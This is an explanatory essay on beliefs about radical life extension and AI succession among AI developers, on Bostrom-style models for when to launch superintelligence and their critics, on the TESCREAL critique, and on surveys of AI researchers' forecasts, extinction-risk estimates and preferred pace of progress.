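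Geraci did his fieldwork as a visiting researcher at Carnegie Mellon's Robotics Institute, according to AI and Faith's *Dr. Robert M Geraci*. He interviewed roboticists, AI researchers and users of the online virtual world Second Life for his 2010 book, also called *Apocalyptic AI*. He found less enthusiasm for these ideas among people at the Institute than in the published writings. *The Popular Appeal of Apocalyptic AI* (Geraci, 2010) reports that many people there told him they had never before discussed Moravec's or Kurzweil's claims, even though Moravec had worked there and many of the older staff had read his first book. Quite a few of the graduate students knew the ideas from science fiction. Geraci concluded that Western robotics research mostly does not depend on religious promises of this kind.

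Geraci also surveyed robotics enthusiasts, recruiting them through the website robots.net and elsewhere. Thirty per cent had read at least one book of the type he was studying, but the respondents were self-selected hobbyists, and reading Kurzweil does not imply agreeing with him. Geraci thought that belief in the Singularity was more widespread in AI than in robotics. His evidence was mostly conference sessions and a quip by the computer scientist Jaron Lanier, who said that Singularity books were as common in computer science departments as pictures of the Rapture in evangelical bookshops. In 2008 the engineering magazine *IEEE Spectrum* published a special report on the Singularity. Most contributors thought that a computer could in principle equal the brain, but nearly all of them thought this was centuries away.

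The religious parallel is close, but similar ideas can have separate origins. Anyone who fears death may imagine a world without it, and almost all of these authors reject the Judaeo-Christian God. Geraci himself acknowledged, in AI and Faith's *Professor Robert Geraci Discusses Epic and Alternative Life in AI*, that a scholar of religion may be inclined to see religion wherever he goes. The resemblance does not affect whether the forecasts are correct, a question he deliberately left aside.

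He has stronger evidence of influence outside the laboratory. The US Congress invited Kurzweil to speak in favour of a national nanotechnology programme. Google helped to fund Singularity University, a Californian training centre co-founded by Kurzweil, and more than 1,200 people applied for the 40 places on its first graduate course. A few authors had reached politicians, investors and ambitious students, though many working roboticists paid them little attention.

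That was before the leading AI companies became so large, and a more recent anecdote suggests that the ideas now circulate socially among people who work on AI. *Are 'mind children' the future of reproduction?* (Spinney, 2026) describes a dinner party in Silicon Valley at which every guest worked in AI. According to a European researcher who was there, the host marvelled that theirs was the last generation that would need to think about having children biologically, because people could upload their minds instead. The account is one guest's paraphrase, and the other guests' views are unknown.

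Founders' essays have a similar limitation. A collection of them will make visionary beliefs look more common than they are, because someone who regards AI as a useful branch of engineering has much less reason to publish an essay on the future of intelligence. The essays are good evidence of what Altman, Amodei or Sutton has chosen to say in public, and these men can direct money, staff and attention towards what they believe. Estimating how many researchers share those beliefs requires asking people who have not published such essays.

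## Arguments from these ideas to faster or more cautious development

Dario Amodei and Eliezer Yudkowsky both hope that people will one day live far longer. Yudkowsky wants a worldwide ban on advanced AI, while Amodei leads a company that is building it. Their shared hope does not determine how fast AI should be developed, because that also depends on whose lives count and on how much safer AI would become if people waited.

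### The cost of delay and the cost of extinction

The best-known argument about this trade-off, Bostrom's *Astronomical Waste* (2003), starts as a case for speed. Bostrom pointed out that stars are already burning energy that could support worthwhile lives, and he estimated how many potential lives are lost with each second of delay. The Virgo Supercluster, which includes the Milky Way, has about ten trillion stars. If ten billion people could live around an average star, more than ten trillion potential lives would be lost for each second of delay in settling the supercluster. If advanced computers ran simulated human minds instead, the loss would be about 10²⁹ lives a second.

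Bostrom concluded that people who want as many good lives as possible should put safety first, even though these numbers seem to make faster technology more valuable than almost any other cause. Galaxies last for billions of years, whereas any delay that people could realistically cause would last years or decades, so it would lose only a tiny fraction of the future that extinction would eliminate. Bostrom calculated that cutting existential risk by one percentage point would be worth a delay of more than 10 million years.

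To see where this figure comes from, suppose that the usable future lasts a billion years and is equally valuable throughout. A delay of 10 million years loses 1 per cent of it. Lowering the risk of extinction by one percentage point makes that future 1 per cent more likely, or slightly more if the risk was high to begin with. The loss and the gain roughly cancel out, and a longer future would justify an even longer delay. By the same reasoning, a 50-year delay would be worthwhile if it lowered the risk by five millionths of a percentage point.

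The part of the argument that favours speed has largely dropped out of use. According to the Effective Altruism Forum's entry *Astronomical waste*, writers now typically use the phrase for the loss from never expanding into space, rather than the loss from expanding late.

The conclusion depends on counting possible future people as much as present ones and treating the creation of a happy life as a benefit. Some critics also distrust the numbers. AlgorithmWatch's *Engaging with Long term AI Risk Narratives* (2025) includes the objection that large hypothetical figures look neutral but draw attention away from immediate harms that are harder to quantify. Nobody can measure a risk to within millionths of a percentage point, either. Bostrom ranks safety above speed, but his argument does not establish that a particular slowdown would reduce the risk. A ban could raise it, for example, if research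 moved to a less careful country.

Waiting may also be dangerous. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (Binder, 2021) compares the one-off risk of launching superintelligence with other risks that continue every year until it arrives. If superintelligence would end those other risks, people should launch it once further waiting would add more risk from them than it would remove from the launch. Binder was surprised by how easily accepting a risk of a few per cent could be rational for humanity. People who cared only about their own survival should accept an even higher risk.

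### If only people alive today count

Bostrom's 2003 article already contained the case for speed that he developed much later. A *person-affecting* view considers only the welfare of people who exist now or will exist anyway, so it excludes the trillions of possible people. Extinction would still be terrible on this view, because it would take perhaps 40 years from each living person. But old age will kill those people too, and rapid progress might save some of them. Bostrom concluded that someone with this view has to balance the dangers of extinction and old age.

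About 170,000 people die every day, which comes to roughly 0.75 per cent of the world's population a year. To illustrate the balance between faster and more cautious development, suppose that AI would end all such deaths if it went well and kill everyone if it went badly. With eight billion people alive, 60 million people would die during a year's delay.

If the chance of disaster is 10 per cent, launching at once leaves 7.2 billion survivors on average. If everyone waits a year, 7.94 billion people are alive at the launch. If safety work has cut the risk to 9 per cent by then, the average number of survivors rises to 7.23 billion. If the risk is still 9.5 per cent, the number falls to 7.19 billion. Waiting leaves more survivors than launching at once only if the risk falls by more than about 0.7 percentage points. For smaller starting risks, the threshold is closer to 0.75 points, which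 matches the share of people who die during the wait.

Changing the assumptions moves the break-even point enormously:

| Whose lives count | What successful AI would do | Cut in AI risk needed to justify a one-year delay |
|---|---|---|
| People alive today | End all deaths | About 0.75 percentage points |
| People alive today | Give each person it rescues ten more years | About 0.2 points |
| People alive today | Save no lives | Any cut at all |
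| Everyone who might ever live | Open up a billion-year future | About 0.0000001 points |
| Everyone who might ever live | Open up that future and end other dangers that carry a 0.1 per cent yearly risk of extinction | About 0.1 points |

The second row shows the case in which AI does not cure ageing. Sixty million people would each lose ten years of life because of the delay, or 600 million years in total. If humanity went extinct, eight billion people would lose an average of 40 years each, or 320 billion years in total. The loss from delay is about 0.2 per cent of the loss from extinction.

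When Marc Andreessen equates delay with murder, he counts only the 60 million deaths, because he rejects the idea that AI might kill everyone.

### Bostrom's case for a short wait

Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, applied the person-affecting view to AI in much more detail. He compares building superintelligence to a risky operation for a patient with severe heart disease. The operation might kill the patient, who will otherwise die of the disease. Bostrom thinks this is a better comparison than Russian roulette, which others had used.

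His simplest model offers a choice between launching superintelligence now and never launching it. Without it, the average person has about 40 years left. With it, Bostrom assumes, medicine could hold everyone's risk of death at the level of a healthy 20-year-old, which works out at a life expectancy of around 1,400 years. If *x* is the chance that the launch kills everyone, it raises life expectancy whenever

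(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40.

This holds for any *x* below about 97 per cent. If AI added only 20 years to the average person's remaining life, the same calculation would give a limit of 33 per cent. Most of the tolerance for risk therefore comes from the transhumanist assumption that ageing can be defeated.

People can also wait and launch later, so Bostrom worked out the best delay. Let *p* be the risk if people launched today, *r* the rate at which safety work reduces it, *m*₀ the yearly death rate now and *m*₁ the death rate after a successful launch. The delay that gives living people the most years on average is

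*t* = (1/*r*) × ln[*p*(*m*₀ + *r*) / (*m*₀ − *m*₁)],

or zero if this comes out negative. Bostrom sets *m*₀ at 2.5 per cent, because people with a constant 2.5 per cent chance of dying each year would live another 40 years on average. The formula then gives these delays:

| Risk if launched today | Risk falls by 1% of itself a year | By 10% | By 50% | By 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | None | None | 0.6 years | 0.7 years |
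| 20% | None | 0.7 years | 2.6 years | 1.3 years |
| 50% | None | 9.4 years | 3.9 years | 1.7 years |

The longest waits before launch occur when safety progress is neither very slow nor very fast, and most of them are still under ten years. Very slow progress favours an immediate launch because waiting achieves little, while very fast progress keeps the wait short because the safety work is soon finished.

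Bostrom's 2.5 per cent death rate makes these waits too short, however. Deaths are concentrated in old age, so only about 0.75 per cent of the people alive today will die in the next year. With a starting risk of 20 per cent that falls by a tenth each year, Bostrom's rate gives a best delay of eight months, while 0.75 per cent gives about 11 years. The true answer would be somewhat lower than 11 years, since today's population will age during the wait, but still far enough above eight months to change the practical advice.

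Bostrom also found that caring less about the distant future, or being unwilling to gamble one's remaining years on a much longer life, generally lengthens the best delay, while expecting a much better life after superintelligence shortens it. People who are old, ill or poor have the most to gain from an early launch, so giving extra weight to the worst off also favours speed.

In his fuller model, safety researchers make their fastest progress just after AGI becomes possible, when they can study the real system. He therefore suggests moving quickly until that point and then being ready to pause for months or a few years before using the system widely ("swift to harbor, slow to berth"). He adds that his analysis does not by itself support any particular policy. A badly designed pause might shift work to military projects or less careful countries, or become permanent, but good anti-ageing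 treatments developed without superintelligence could justify waiting for decades.

### Objections to the surgery comparison

Readers raised many objections when Bostrom posted *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* on LessWrong. Several argued that living people care about more than their own years of life, and also want their children to be happy and humanity to continue. Bostrom replied that people also love their parents, which favours an earlier launch. He added that he would not defend the person-affecting view as the whole truth, but had explored it because it could be part of a sensible view.

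A small concern for posterity is enough to change the result. One commenter modified the model so that people would give up 10 per cent of their life expectancy for the sake of future generations. In the example where the risk starts at 20 per cent and falls by a tenth each year, this change lengthens Bostrom's delay from eight months to nearly 11 years and lowers the risk at launch from 19 per cent to 6 per cent.

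Another reader noticed an odd consequence of a footnote in which Bostrom lets the probability of doom stand for the expected share of people who die. A launch certain to kill 97 per cent of humanity and give the other 3 per cent 1,400 years each would then count as slightly better than no launch, because the average would be 42 years per person. Few people would accept this. The patient in Bostrom's comparison takes a risk for his own benefit, and most people think it matters whether those who bear a risk have agreed to it.

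Commenters also complained that Bostrom had left out fates worse than death, such as permanent servitude to whoever controls the AI. Others thought he should have estimated the chance that ordinary biotechnology will extend lives before AI does, since his case for hurrying depends on AI being the main hope for longer lives. Bostrom agreed that progress in longevity medicine would justify waiting longer for AI, but he considered that progress slow so far.

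Not everyone wants to live for centuries, as one commenter observed, and some people find the prospect repellent. Bostrom considers the view that a person who reaches about 70 has had a full life and gains little from more years. He rejects it, suspecting that it reflects the poor health and loneliness of old age today, but he accepts that it would make the best delay in AI development significantly longer. Valuing much longer lives, as transhumanists do, therefore favours faster development for people who give little weight to future generations.

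### Accelerationist arguments

Effective accelerationists want speed not only because AI might save lives. Some also argue that nobody can stop technological progress. If so, regulators would be bound to fail, and there would be little point in campaigning against them. The argument also overlooks that people choose which technologies to fund and permit.

Believing that technological development is inevitable can change people's attitudes to it. Torres (2026), in *The Overton Window Shifts Toward TESCREAL*, recalls being "mortified" by Ray Kurzweil's estimate that a planet like Earth had only a better than even chance of surviving its technology. Kurzweil's next book persuaded Torres that nothing could stop this development. Torres came to embrace it, although the danger still seemed real, and later worked for Kurzweil as a research assistant. Torres now rejects the idea that it is inevitable.

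Accelerationists have a stronger argument when they warn about concentrated power, and it does not depend on the laws of thermodynamics. Enforcing a long worldwide pause might require extensive surveillance and a strong international authority, which could itself become oppressive. Bostrom includes this among the dangers of a pause. Defenders of a pause can reply that superintelligence might also concentrate power, perhaps in the hands of one company or government. Someone who fears tyranny therefore has to compare the risk of it from a pause with the risk from superintelligence.

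### The case for and against succession

Successionists go further and doubt that humanity's survival is what matters most. Richard Sutton's argument is mainly that succession will happen. A philosophical case for welcoming it needs different steps:

1. A life has value because of what a being can experience, understand or achieve, whatever its species.
2. AI systems could have lives that are valuable in this way.
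3. Such lives could be far better or more numerous than human ones.
4. A future that belongs to AI could therefore be better than a human future, and people should be willing to make way for it.

The first step has wide appeal, since most people would think it wrong to torture an intelligent alien even though it isn't human. Bostrom's 2003 estimates illustrate the third step. He counted simulated minds as human lives and found room for about 10¹⁶ times as many of them as biological people. He did not conclude that people should make way for machines, but someone who wants only to maximise the number of good lives could find that conclusion hard to avoid if the two competed for resources.

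The second step is uncertain because there is no agreed test for machine consciousness. If the AI systems that replaced humanity turned out to feel nothing, successionists who value experience would have given up everything they care about. A conscious successor could still have aims that people would find pointless or cruel.

The argument is weakest at the fourth step, because adding valuable lives is different from replacing existing ones. A successionist has to explain why humanity should disappear, as well as why AI should exist. Parents may hope for a second child more gifted than the first, but this would not justify harming the first. AI systems and humans might not need to compete for space, since the universe has trillions of stars.

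Some philosophers also reject the demand for neutrality between species. Bernard Williams argued in *The Human Prejudice* that people have no point of view outside humanity from which to judge their own importance, and that loyalty to human beings is not like racism. Successionists can reply that racists have also appealed to loyalty, but racism wrongs people who already exist, while deciding not to build a superintelligence does not harm a being that was never created.

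In *What Policymakers and the Public Need to Know*, Maréchal (2026) objects on political grounds, describing the hope for a "worthy successor" as part of a dangerous cult whose wealthy believers want to replace democracy with their own rule. A few company owners have no right to decide for everyone that humanity should end. However, Maréchal does not distinguish people who want to merge with machines from people who would accept being replaced by them.

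Support for succession is compatible with slower development, because someone who wants humanity's successors to be conscious, kind or curious has good reason to check that they will be. Bostrom's reasoning about delay also applies here, since a slightly better chance of good successors for a billion years would be worth far more than getting them a decade earlier.

### The TESCREAL thesis

The computer scientist Timnit Gebru and Émile Torres think most of these positions belong to a single ideology. In a 2024 paper, they asked why companies are trying to build AGI. On *The TESCREAL Bundle*, a page from DAIR, the research institute Gebru founded, they trace much of the motivation to eugenics, the attempt to improve the human population by controlling who has children.

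According to this account, the seven movements in the TESCREAL label share a history. Jaiswal (2025), in *The TESCREAL Bundle*, summarises the paper's distinction between two waves of eugenics. The first began with the Victorian scientist Francis Galton and aimed to change a population over many generations. The second emerged in the 1990s, when advances in genetics suggested that improvements might be possible within a single generation. Transhumanism connects the two waves. Its early advocates included the biologist Julian Huxley, a leading member of the British Eugenics Society, who popularised the word.

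In a conversation in Truthdig's *What's Behind the Race to Create Artificial General Intelligence?*, Torres calls transhumanism the "backbone" of the bundle. Gebru says the link to AGI became clear when she read an early book on AGI co-edited by Ben Goertzel, the AI researcher who helped popularise the term. Goertzel also wrote a manifesto for Cosmism, which looks forward to settling and redesigning the universe. Gebru concluded that he wanted AGI to create "post-humans that are not even human".

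Gebru and Torres base their case on the writings of leading figures, press investigations into funding, and histories of eugenics and transhumanism. They point to people who belong to several of the movements, such as Bostrom, a transhumanist who took part in Extropian discussions and helped found longtermism. They cite racist and other discriminatory remarks by prominent members and a widespread preoccupation with IQ. They also list billionaires who, by their count, have given tens of billions of dollars to these movements. Torres has since cited a *New York Times* profile reporting that Kurzweil and Yudkowsky shaped Amodei's outlook.

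Gebru and Torres regard people who want to accelerate AI and people who fear that it will kill everyone as two branches of the same movement. In the Truthdig conversation, Torres says that both groups imagine people becoming digital, living for ever and colonising space, and that they differ mainly over how likely AGI is to kill everybody. Gebru and Torres also argue that talk of extinction helps companies present themselves as protectors of humanity while they release harmful products. They too recommend caution, because they think engineers cannot properly test a system meant to do everything and should instead build systems with well-defined uses.

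### Replies to Gebru and Torres

Many critics accuse Gebru and Torres of arguing from guilt by association. Huxley's support for eugenics does not make it wrong to cure ageing. The timing also makes it less certain how directly the transhumanist movement descended from Huxley's ideas. Globaia, an organisation that has turned Gebru and Torres's paper into a data set, dates the word "transhumanism" to 1957 and the movement to the late 1980s, about 30 years later.

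Gebru and Torres can answer that discriminatory attitudes persist in these communities. Offensive quotations show that some members hold such views, but finding out how many do would require a survey. The old eugenics and the new also differ ethically in a significant way, because earlier eugenicists often supported compulsory sterilisation, whereas most transhumanists want people to choose enhancements for themselves. Torres thinks that a programme of free choice would restrict freedom in practice. This is a serious prediction about social pressure, and it needs its own evidence.

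Other critics say the seven movements disagree too much to form one ideology. Ozy Brennan objected in the magazine *Asterisk* that Gebru and Torres treat very different philosophies as a monolith. Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, said he had never met a Cosmist. Many effective altruists spend their money on malaria nets and have no interest in uploading their minds. The Extropians distrusted regulators, while Yudkowsky wants governments to shut down advanced AI research everywhere.

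Torres's account of the two branches partly answers this objection, since people can share a vision of the future and still disagree about how to reach it. But if people with the same ideology want anything from maximum speed to a worldwide ban, knowing a researcher's ideology is not enough to tell which policy they prefer. One would also need to know how likely they think a catastrophe is.

Concern about losing control of AI is also common among people outside these movements. Alan Turing warned of it decades before an organised transhumanist movement existed, and neither Geoffrey Hinton nor Yoshua Bengio built his reputation in any of the seven communities. Hinton's and Bengio's worries may owe something to Bostrom's or Yudkowsky's arguments, but a person can accept an argument about risk without supporting plans to colonise the galaxy.

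Gebru and Torres acknowledge that many people who work on AGI do not hold these views, but claim that the ideologies drive the race to build it anyway. In *TESCREAL*, a later reference entry, Torres says that the movement has been enormously influential in Silicon Valley since about 2015. But technical progress, the prospect of huge profits and rivalry between the United States and China also drove the race. The philosopher Seth Lazar has complained that the thesis ignores many other strands in the history of AI. Separating these causes would require comparing companies or researchers with similar money and opportunities but different beliefs, whereas Gebru and Torres's evidence comes mostly from people they chose because of their connection to the movements.

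## Surveys of researchers' forecasts and preferred pace of progress

Gebru and Torres wrote mainly about prominent people. Since 2016, Katja Grace of the Berkeley research group AI Impacts and her colleagues have repeatedly surveyed large numbers of ordinary AI researchers about what they expect from AI. The surveys cover forecasts and a few preferences, not philosophical views, but they can still show whether researchers who are hopeful about AI also fear it, and whether they want it to arrive sooner.

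### The Expert Survey on Progress in AI

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, describes the survey's 2022 and 2023 waves. It appeared in the *Journal of Artificial Intelligence Research* in October 2025, two years after the second wave. For that wave, the team defined an AI researcher as anyone who had published in 2022 at one of five leading conferences or in one leading journal. They found working email addresses for 18,459 of these researchers, offered them $50 each, and received 2,778 responses (15 per cent). The invitation described the topic only as the future of AI progress, which gave people less chance to accept or decline based on their opinions.

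Most questions went to a random subset of respondents, so nobody answered all of them and the survey took only about 16 minutes. Random assignment also let the team word the same question differently for different groups. Because the groups differed only by chance, any large gap between their answers had to come from the wording.

Forecast dates depended heavily on how the question was worded. The survey defined "high-level machine intelligence" as the point at which unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Half of the respondents gave the number of years until this had a 10, 50 or 90 per cent chance of being feasible. The other half gave the probability that it would be feasible within 10, 20 and 40 years. The 50 per cent point was 17 years away with the first wording and 34 years away with the second.

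The team fitted a curve to each person's three answers and averaged the curves, which put the 50 per cent point in 2047. Other respondents forecast when machines would be able to do every *occupation*, which sounds like almost the same achievement, but their 50 per cent point was 2116. Few researchers seem to have a settled date in mind. A study that classed them as believers or sceptics by their forecast dates would therefore partly be sorting them by which question they happened to get.

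### Hope and fear in the same person

Respondents also assigned probabilities to five long-run outcomes for humanity, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)", assuming that high-level machine intelligence would one day exist. Sixty-eight per cent thought good outcomes more likely than bad ones, but 58 per cent gave extremely bad outcomes at least a 5 per cent chance, and 38 per cent gave them at least 10 per cent.

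These results are compatible because a researcher can expect AI to turn out well and still see a serious risk of disaster. For example, a researcher might give a 15 per cent chance to extremely good outcomes, 40 to good, 20 to neutral, 20 to bad and 5 to extremely bad. She would then think a good result more than twice as likely as a bad one, while seeing a 1 in 20 chance of something like extinction. Of the respondents who leaned towards good outcomes, 48 per cent, or about a third of everyone surveyed, gave extremely bad ones at least a 5 per cent chance. Of the pessimists, 59 per cent gave extremely good outcomes at least a 5 per cent chance.

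Optimism and concern about AI can both come from the belief that it will be extraordinarily powerful. Someone who expects AI to change little has no reason to expect an extremely good or extremely bad outcome. Consistent with this, the average probabilities that respondents gave to extremely good and extremely bad outcomes both fell slightly between 2022 and 2023.

A further set of questions asked directly about extinction, or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. Each person saw one of three versions, and Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024), in a preprint of *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, give the full results:

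| Possible event | Median | Average |
|---|---|---|
| Future AI advances cause extinction or similar disempowerment | 5% | 16.2% |
| Future AI advances cause it within 100 years | 5% | 14.4% |
| Human inability to control advanced AI causes it | 10% | 19.4% |

The averages are higher than the medians because a minority gave very high numbers. Respondents rated loss of control as more probable than the first event in the table, which is inconsistent because loss of control is only one of the ways AI advances could cause extinction. When people divided 100 per cent among five outcomes, they gave extremely bad ones an average of only 9 per cent, although that category is at least as broad as the events in the table. The exact percentages are therefore not very reliable. The finding that most researchers do not dismiss the danger is much more stable, since a majority gave at least 5 per cent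 on all four questions.

Many of the same researchers think other people's fears are misinformed, with 55 per cent saying that people's concerns about future AI risks come "almost entirely" or "to a large extent" from misunderstandings of AI research. This view is consistent with believing that AI poses real risks, since the public may fear the wrong ones.

### Differences between groups

Region made the clearest difference. Respondents who took their first degree in Asia expected high-level machine intelligence 11 years earlier than the rest. Their median for extremely good outcomes was 15 per cent, compared with 10 per cent for those educated in North America. Greater hope again went with greater fear, as their median on the direct extinction questions was 10 per cent, compared with 5 per cent for those educated in North America and Europe. Women, only about one in ten of those surveyed,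 generally expected less extreme outcomes in both directions.

Researchers in industry and academia gave similar forecasts. The median probability of extremely good outcomes was 12.75 per cent among industry researchers and 10 per cent among academics, and the median for extremely bad outcomes was 5 per cent in both groups. If working for a company makes people play down catastrophe, the effect is too small to see in these medians. However, "industry" here covers every kind of company, and few of these researchers would have been building the most powerful models.

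Seniority did not matter much either. Among all respondents, 58 per cent gave extremely bad outcomes at least a 5 per cent chance, compared with 56 per cent of those with more than 10,000 citations and 48 per cent of those with at least 20 years in their field.

People who had thought a lot about the question gave a median 9 per cent chance of extinction, compared with 5 per cent for those who had thought little about it. Grace and colleagues point out that reflection may raise people's estimates, or worried people may be more inclined to reflect.

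The comparisons by sector and seniority also help to judge whether the 15 per cent who replied resemble the 85 per cent who did not. The team used public information to compare samples of both, and found that industry researchers, women and highly cited authors were under-represented among respondents. Respondents from these groups answered much like everyone else, except that women's forecasts were more moderate, so the under-representation cannot have distorted the results much.

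That check cannot detect differences in attitude that do not appear in public records. Suppose that researchers who saw at least a 10 per cent chance of an extremely bad outcome were twice as likely to reply as the others. Their true share would then be about 23 per cent instead of 38. Even with an error that large, almost a quarter of the field would still be seriously worried.

### More safety research, without agreement on speed

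Support for safety research has grown over the life of the survey, while hope has declined somewhat:

| | 2016 | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Want society to give AI safety research more priority | 49% | 68% | 70% |
| Median probability of extremely good outcomes | 20% | 10% | 10% |
| Median probability of extremely bad outcomes | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| Year with a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence | 2061 | 2060 | 2047 |

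Almost all of the growth in support for safety research came before 2022, before the launch of ChatGPT and the public alarm of 2023. Researchers may have come to see safety as a normal technical subject, or begun to take problems with existing systems more seriously. Rising fear of extremely bad outcomes cannot easily explain the growth, because the median probability researchers gave to such outcomes stayed at 5 per cent. The survey defined safety research broadly enough to include making AI systems easier to interpret and policy work on spreading AI's benefits.

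Respondents were also less concerned about the alignment problem than the 70 per cent suggests. They read a summary of the computer scientist Stuart Russell's argument that an advanced AI system will give people exactly what they ask for rather than what they want. Fifty-four per cent called this a very important problem or one of the most important in the field, and 57 per cent thought it harder than other problems in AI. But respondents did not generally think it was more valuable to work on today than other problems.

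A new question in 2023 asked what rate of global AI progress over the next five years would make respondents most optimistic about humanity's future:

| Preferred rate of progress | Share of respondents |
|---|---|
| Much slower | 5% |
| Somewhat slower | 30% |
| Current speed | 27% |
| Somewhat faster | 23% |
| Much faster | 16% |

According to the unrounded figures in the preprint, 38.4 per cent of respondents preferred faster progress and 34.7 per cent preferred slower progress. Three times as many wanted much faster progress as wanted much slower progress.

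Grace and colleagues do not break these answers down by optimism or any other belief, but the totals limit how much the groups can overlap. If 68 per cent of researchers lean towards good outcomes and only 38 per cent want faster progress, then at least 30 per cent, or more than four in ten of the optimists, do not want AI to speed up. By the same arithmetic, at least half of the people who wanted more priority for safety research did not want slower progress. So neither optimism about AI nor support for safety work is a reliable guide to a researcher's preferred speed. The actual overlaps could be calculated from the anonymised data the team has released.

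Respondents to the pace question also had to assume that any change in speed would affect all projects equally, which removed the worry that less careful developers would carry on during a slowdown. Someone who answered "somewhat slower" might therefore oppose a pause by only one company or country. The question was also about what pace would make respondents feel optimistic, and a person can feel more optimistic about slower progress without supporting a law to bring it about.

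### Whom researchers trusted in 2019

Views on rules for AI depend partly on who would write and enforce them. In 2019, Baobao Zhang, Markus Anderljung and colleagues asked about this in a survey of researchers who had published at two of the same conferences in 2018. Of the 2,652 people invited, 524 (about 20 per cent) took part.

In *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2021), Zhang's team reported that respondents had high trust in international and scientific organisations to shape AI in the public interest, moderate trust in most Western technology companies, and low trust in Facebook, Chinese technology companies and national militaries. An overwhelming majority opposed researchers working on lethal autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without a person's decision. Respondents objected less to other military work, such as logistics software.

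A strong majority of the 2019 respondents wanted safety research to have higher priority. A majority also thought research institutions should review work for possible harms before publishing it. This was a real concession from a field that prizes open publication, though such review would leave control with other scientists, whom respondents trusted, rather than with a government.

These researchers were also hopeful about the long run. Grace and colleagues note that their median probability was 20 per cent for extremely good outcomes and 2 per cent for extremely bad ones. People with little fear of extinction thus supported safety research and publication review, perhaps because they had more ordinary harms in mind. The answers on trust predate ChatGPT and the enormous growth of the companies concerned, and opinions of those companies may have changed in either direction.

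### Do the questions presuppose the danger?

Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, declined to take part in Grace's 2023 survey. He told *Scientific American* in January 2024 that many of its questions came from the perspective of people worried about existential risk. He pointed out that some questions require respondents to assume that high-level machine intelligence will exist, which not everyone in the field accepts.

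He is right about the question that produced the 68 and 38 per cent figures. A researcher who thinks there is an even chance that anyone will ever build such a machine, and a 10 per cent chance of disaster if someone does, sees a 5 per cent risk overall. News reports that leave out the "if" double that person's estimate of the risk. However, the direct questions about extinction do not assume that the machine will be built, and the answers to them were no lower, even though respondents were free to answer zero.

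A subtler version of the objection, and one harder to dismiss, is that asking people to put a percentage on human extinction implies that the risk is worth quantifying, and people who are not used to very small probabilities may write 5 per cent when they mean "unlikely". Grace and colleagues mention a study by Ezra Karger's team in which college graduates' estimates of AI's existential risk differed by a factor of nearly a million depending on how the question was put, and were much lower after the graduates saw the odds of other rare events. The same team found that the median estimate for extinction caused by AI before 2100 was 3 per cent among AI experts and 0.38 per cent among "superforecasters", people with outstanding records in forecasting competitions. AI researchers are better with numbers than the average graduate, but the survey's 5 per cent median might well have been lower if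 they had seen similar examples first.

Surveys that don't ask for probabilities provide another check on these forecasts. In 2022 Julian Michael's team asked researchers in computational linguistics whether AI decisions could plausibly cause a catastrophe this century at least as bad as an all-out nuclear war, and 36 per cent agreed. Only 327 of the 6,323 people in the target population took part, a much lower response rate than in Grace's survey.

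Grace replied to Dietterich's criticism in the same *Scientific American* article. She said it was important to know whether most AI researchers consider existential risk a concern, and that at least one survey should ask, though not to the exclusion of everything else. Her own survey also asked respondents to rate 11 worrying scenarios, and 86 per cent thought the spread of false information deserved substantial or extreme concern. A powerful AI system with badly set goals ranked seventh. A later survey found that only 3 per cent of researchers name existential risk as their main worry. A researcher can give extinction a 5 per cent chance and still worry more about something that is already happening.

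Grace and colleagues also address the suspicion that most of their respondents had an ideological interest in the subject. Only 10 per cent said they had given "a great deal" of thought to the social effects of smarter-than-human machines. This is good evidence that the respondents were not mostly activists, but weaker evidence about their ideology, since people can absorb strong convictions about technology from colleagues without thinking hard about them.

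Open Philanthropy and the Survival and Flourishing Fund funded the survey, and both support work on existential risk, which is a fair reason to examine the questions closely. To guard against bias, the team registered its planned analysis in advance and released the data. These steps make it difficult to hide inconvenient answers, but they don't show whether the survey asked the right questions.

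### What has changed since 2023

The 2023 respondents answered less than a year after ChatGPT launched, and some of their forecasts have already failed. According to Grace and colleagues, they expected it to be 27 years before AI could solve a long-standing mathematical problem such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, seven famous questions that each carry a million-dollar reward. OpenAI's agents solved one, on the equations of fluid flow, in September 2026, as Live Science reported that month. That was about 24 years earlier than forecast. AI Impacts does not seem to have published a later wave, so nobody knows how the same population would now answer the questions on risk and speed.

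Sandle (2026), in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, reports a new survey of AI researchers in which more than half favoured slowing or stopping frontier development, meaning work on the most powerful models. This suggests greater caution, but the result is not directly comparable with the 35 per cent who preferred slower progress in 2023. The earlier question covered all AI progress and had no option to stop, so some respondents who preferred the current overall pace might already have supported limits at the frontier.

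The best current source on experts' expectations is the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which the Forecasting Research Institute has run since 2025. It asks mostly the same people new questions about every month, so it can track how individuals change their minds. Its experts are a broader group than Grace's respondents. Of the 277 in LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025), 63 were computer scientists, 57 worked in industry, and the other 157 were economists or staff of policy think tanks.

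The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports on a survey wave from April and May 2026. The survey defined AGI as a commercially available system that outperforms 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The median expert saw an 80 per cent chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. Assuming that happens, the median expected date was 2050 among experts and 2047 among superforecasters. Of the experts, 57.5 per cent expected AI to have a positive effect on the United States over the next 20 years, but 68 per cent thought it would make people worse at forming meaningful relationships.

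These dates may again prove too late. In an earlier wave, the panel's median expert predicted that the best AI system would score 33 per cent on a set of hard programming problems by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached that score on one recent set soon after the survey closed, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*.

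For the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), the panel estimated the chance that AI would directly cause the deaths of more than a tenth of the world's people within five years. Each expert considered two possible worlds. In the slow one, AI is still just a capable assistant in 2030. In the rapid one, it matches or surpasses the best humans at both mental and physical tasks by then. The median answers were:

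| World | Catastrophe by 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow AI progress | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid AI progress | 1% | 5% | 10% |

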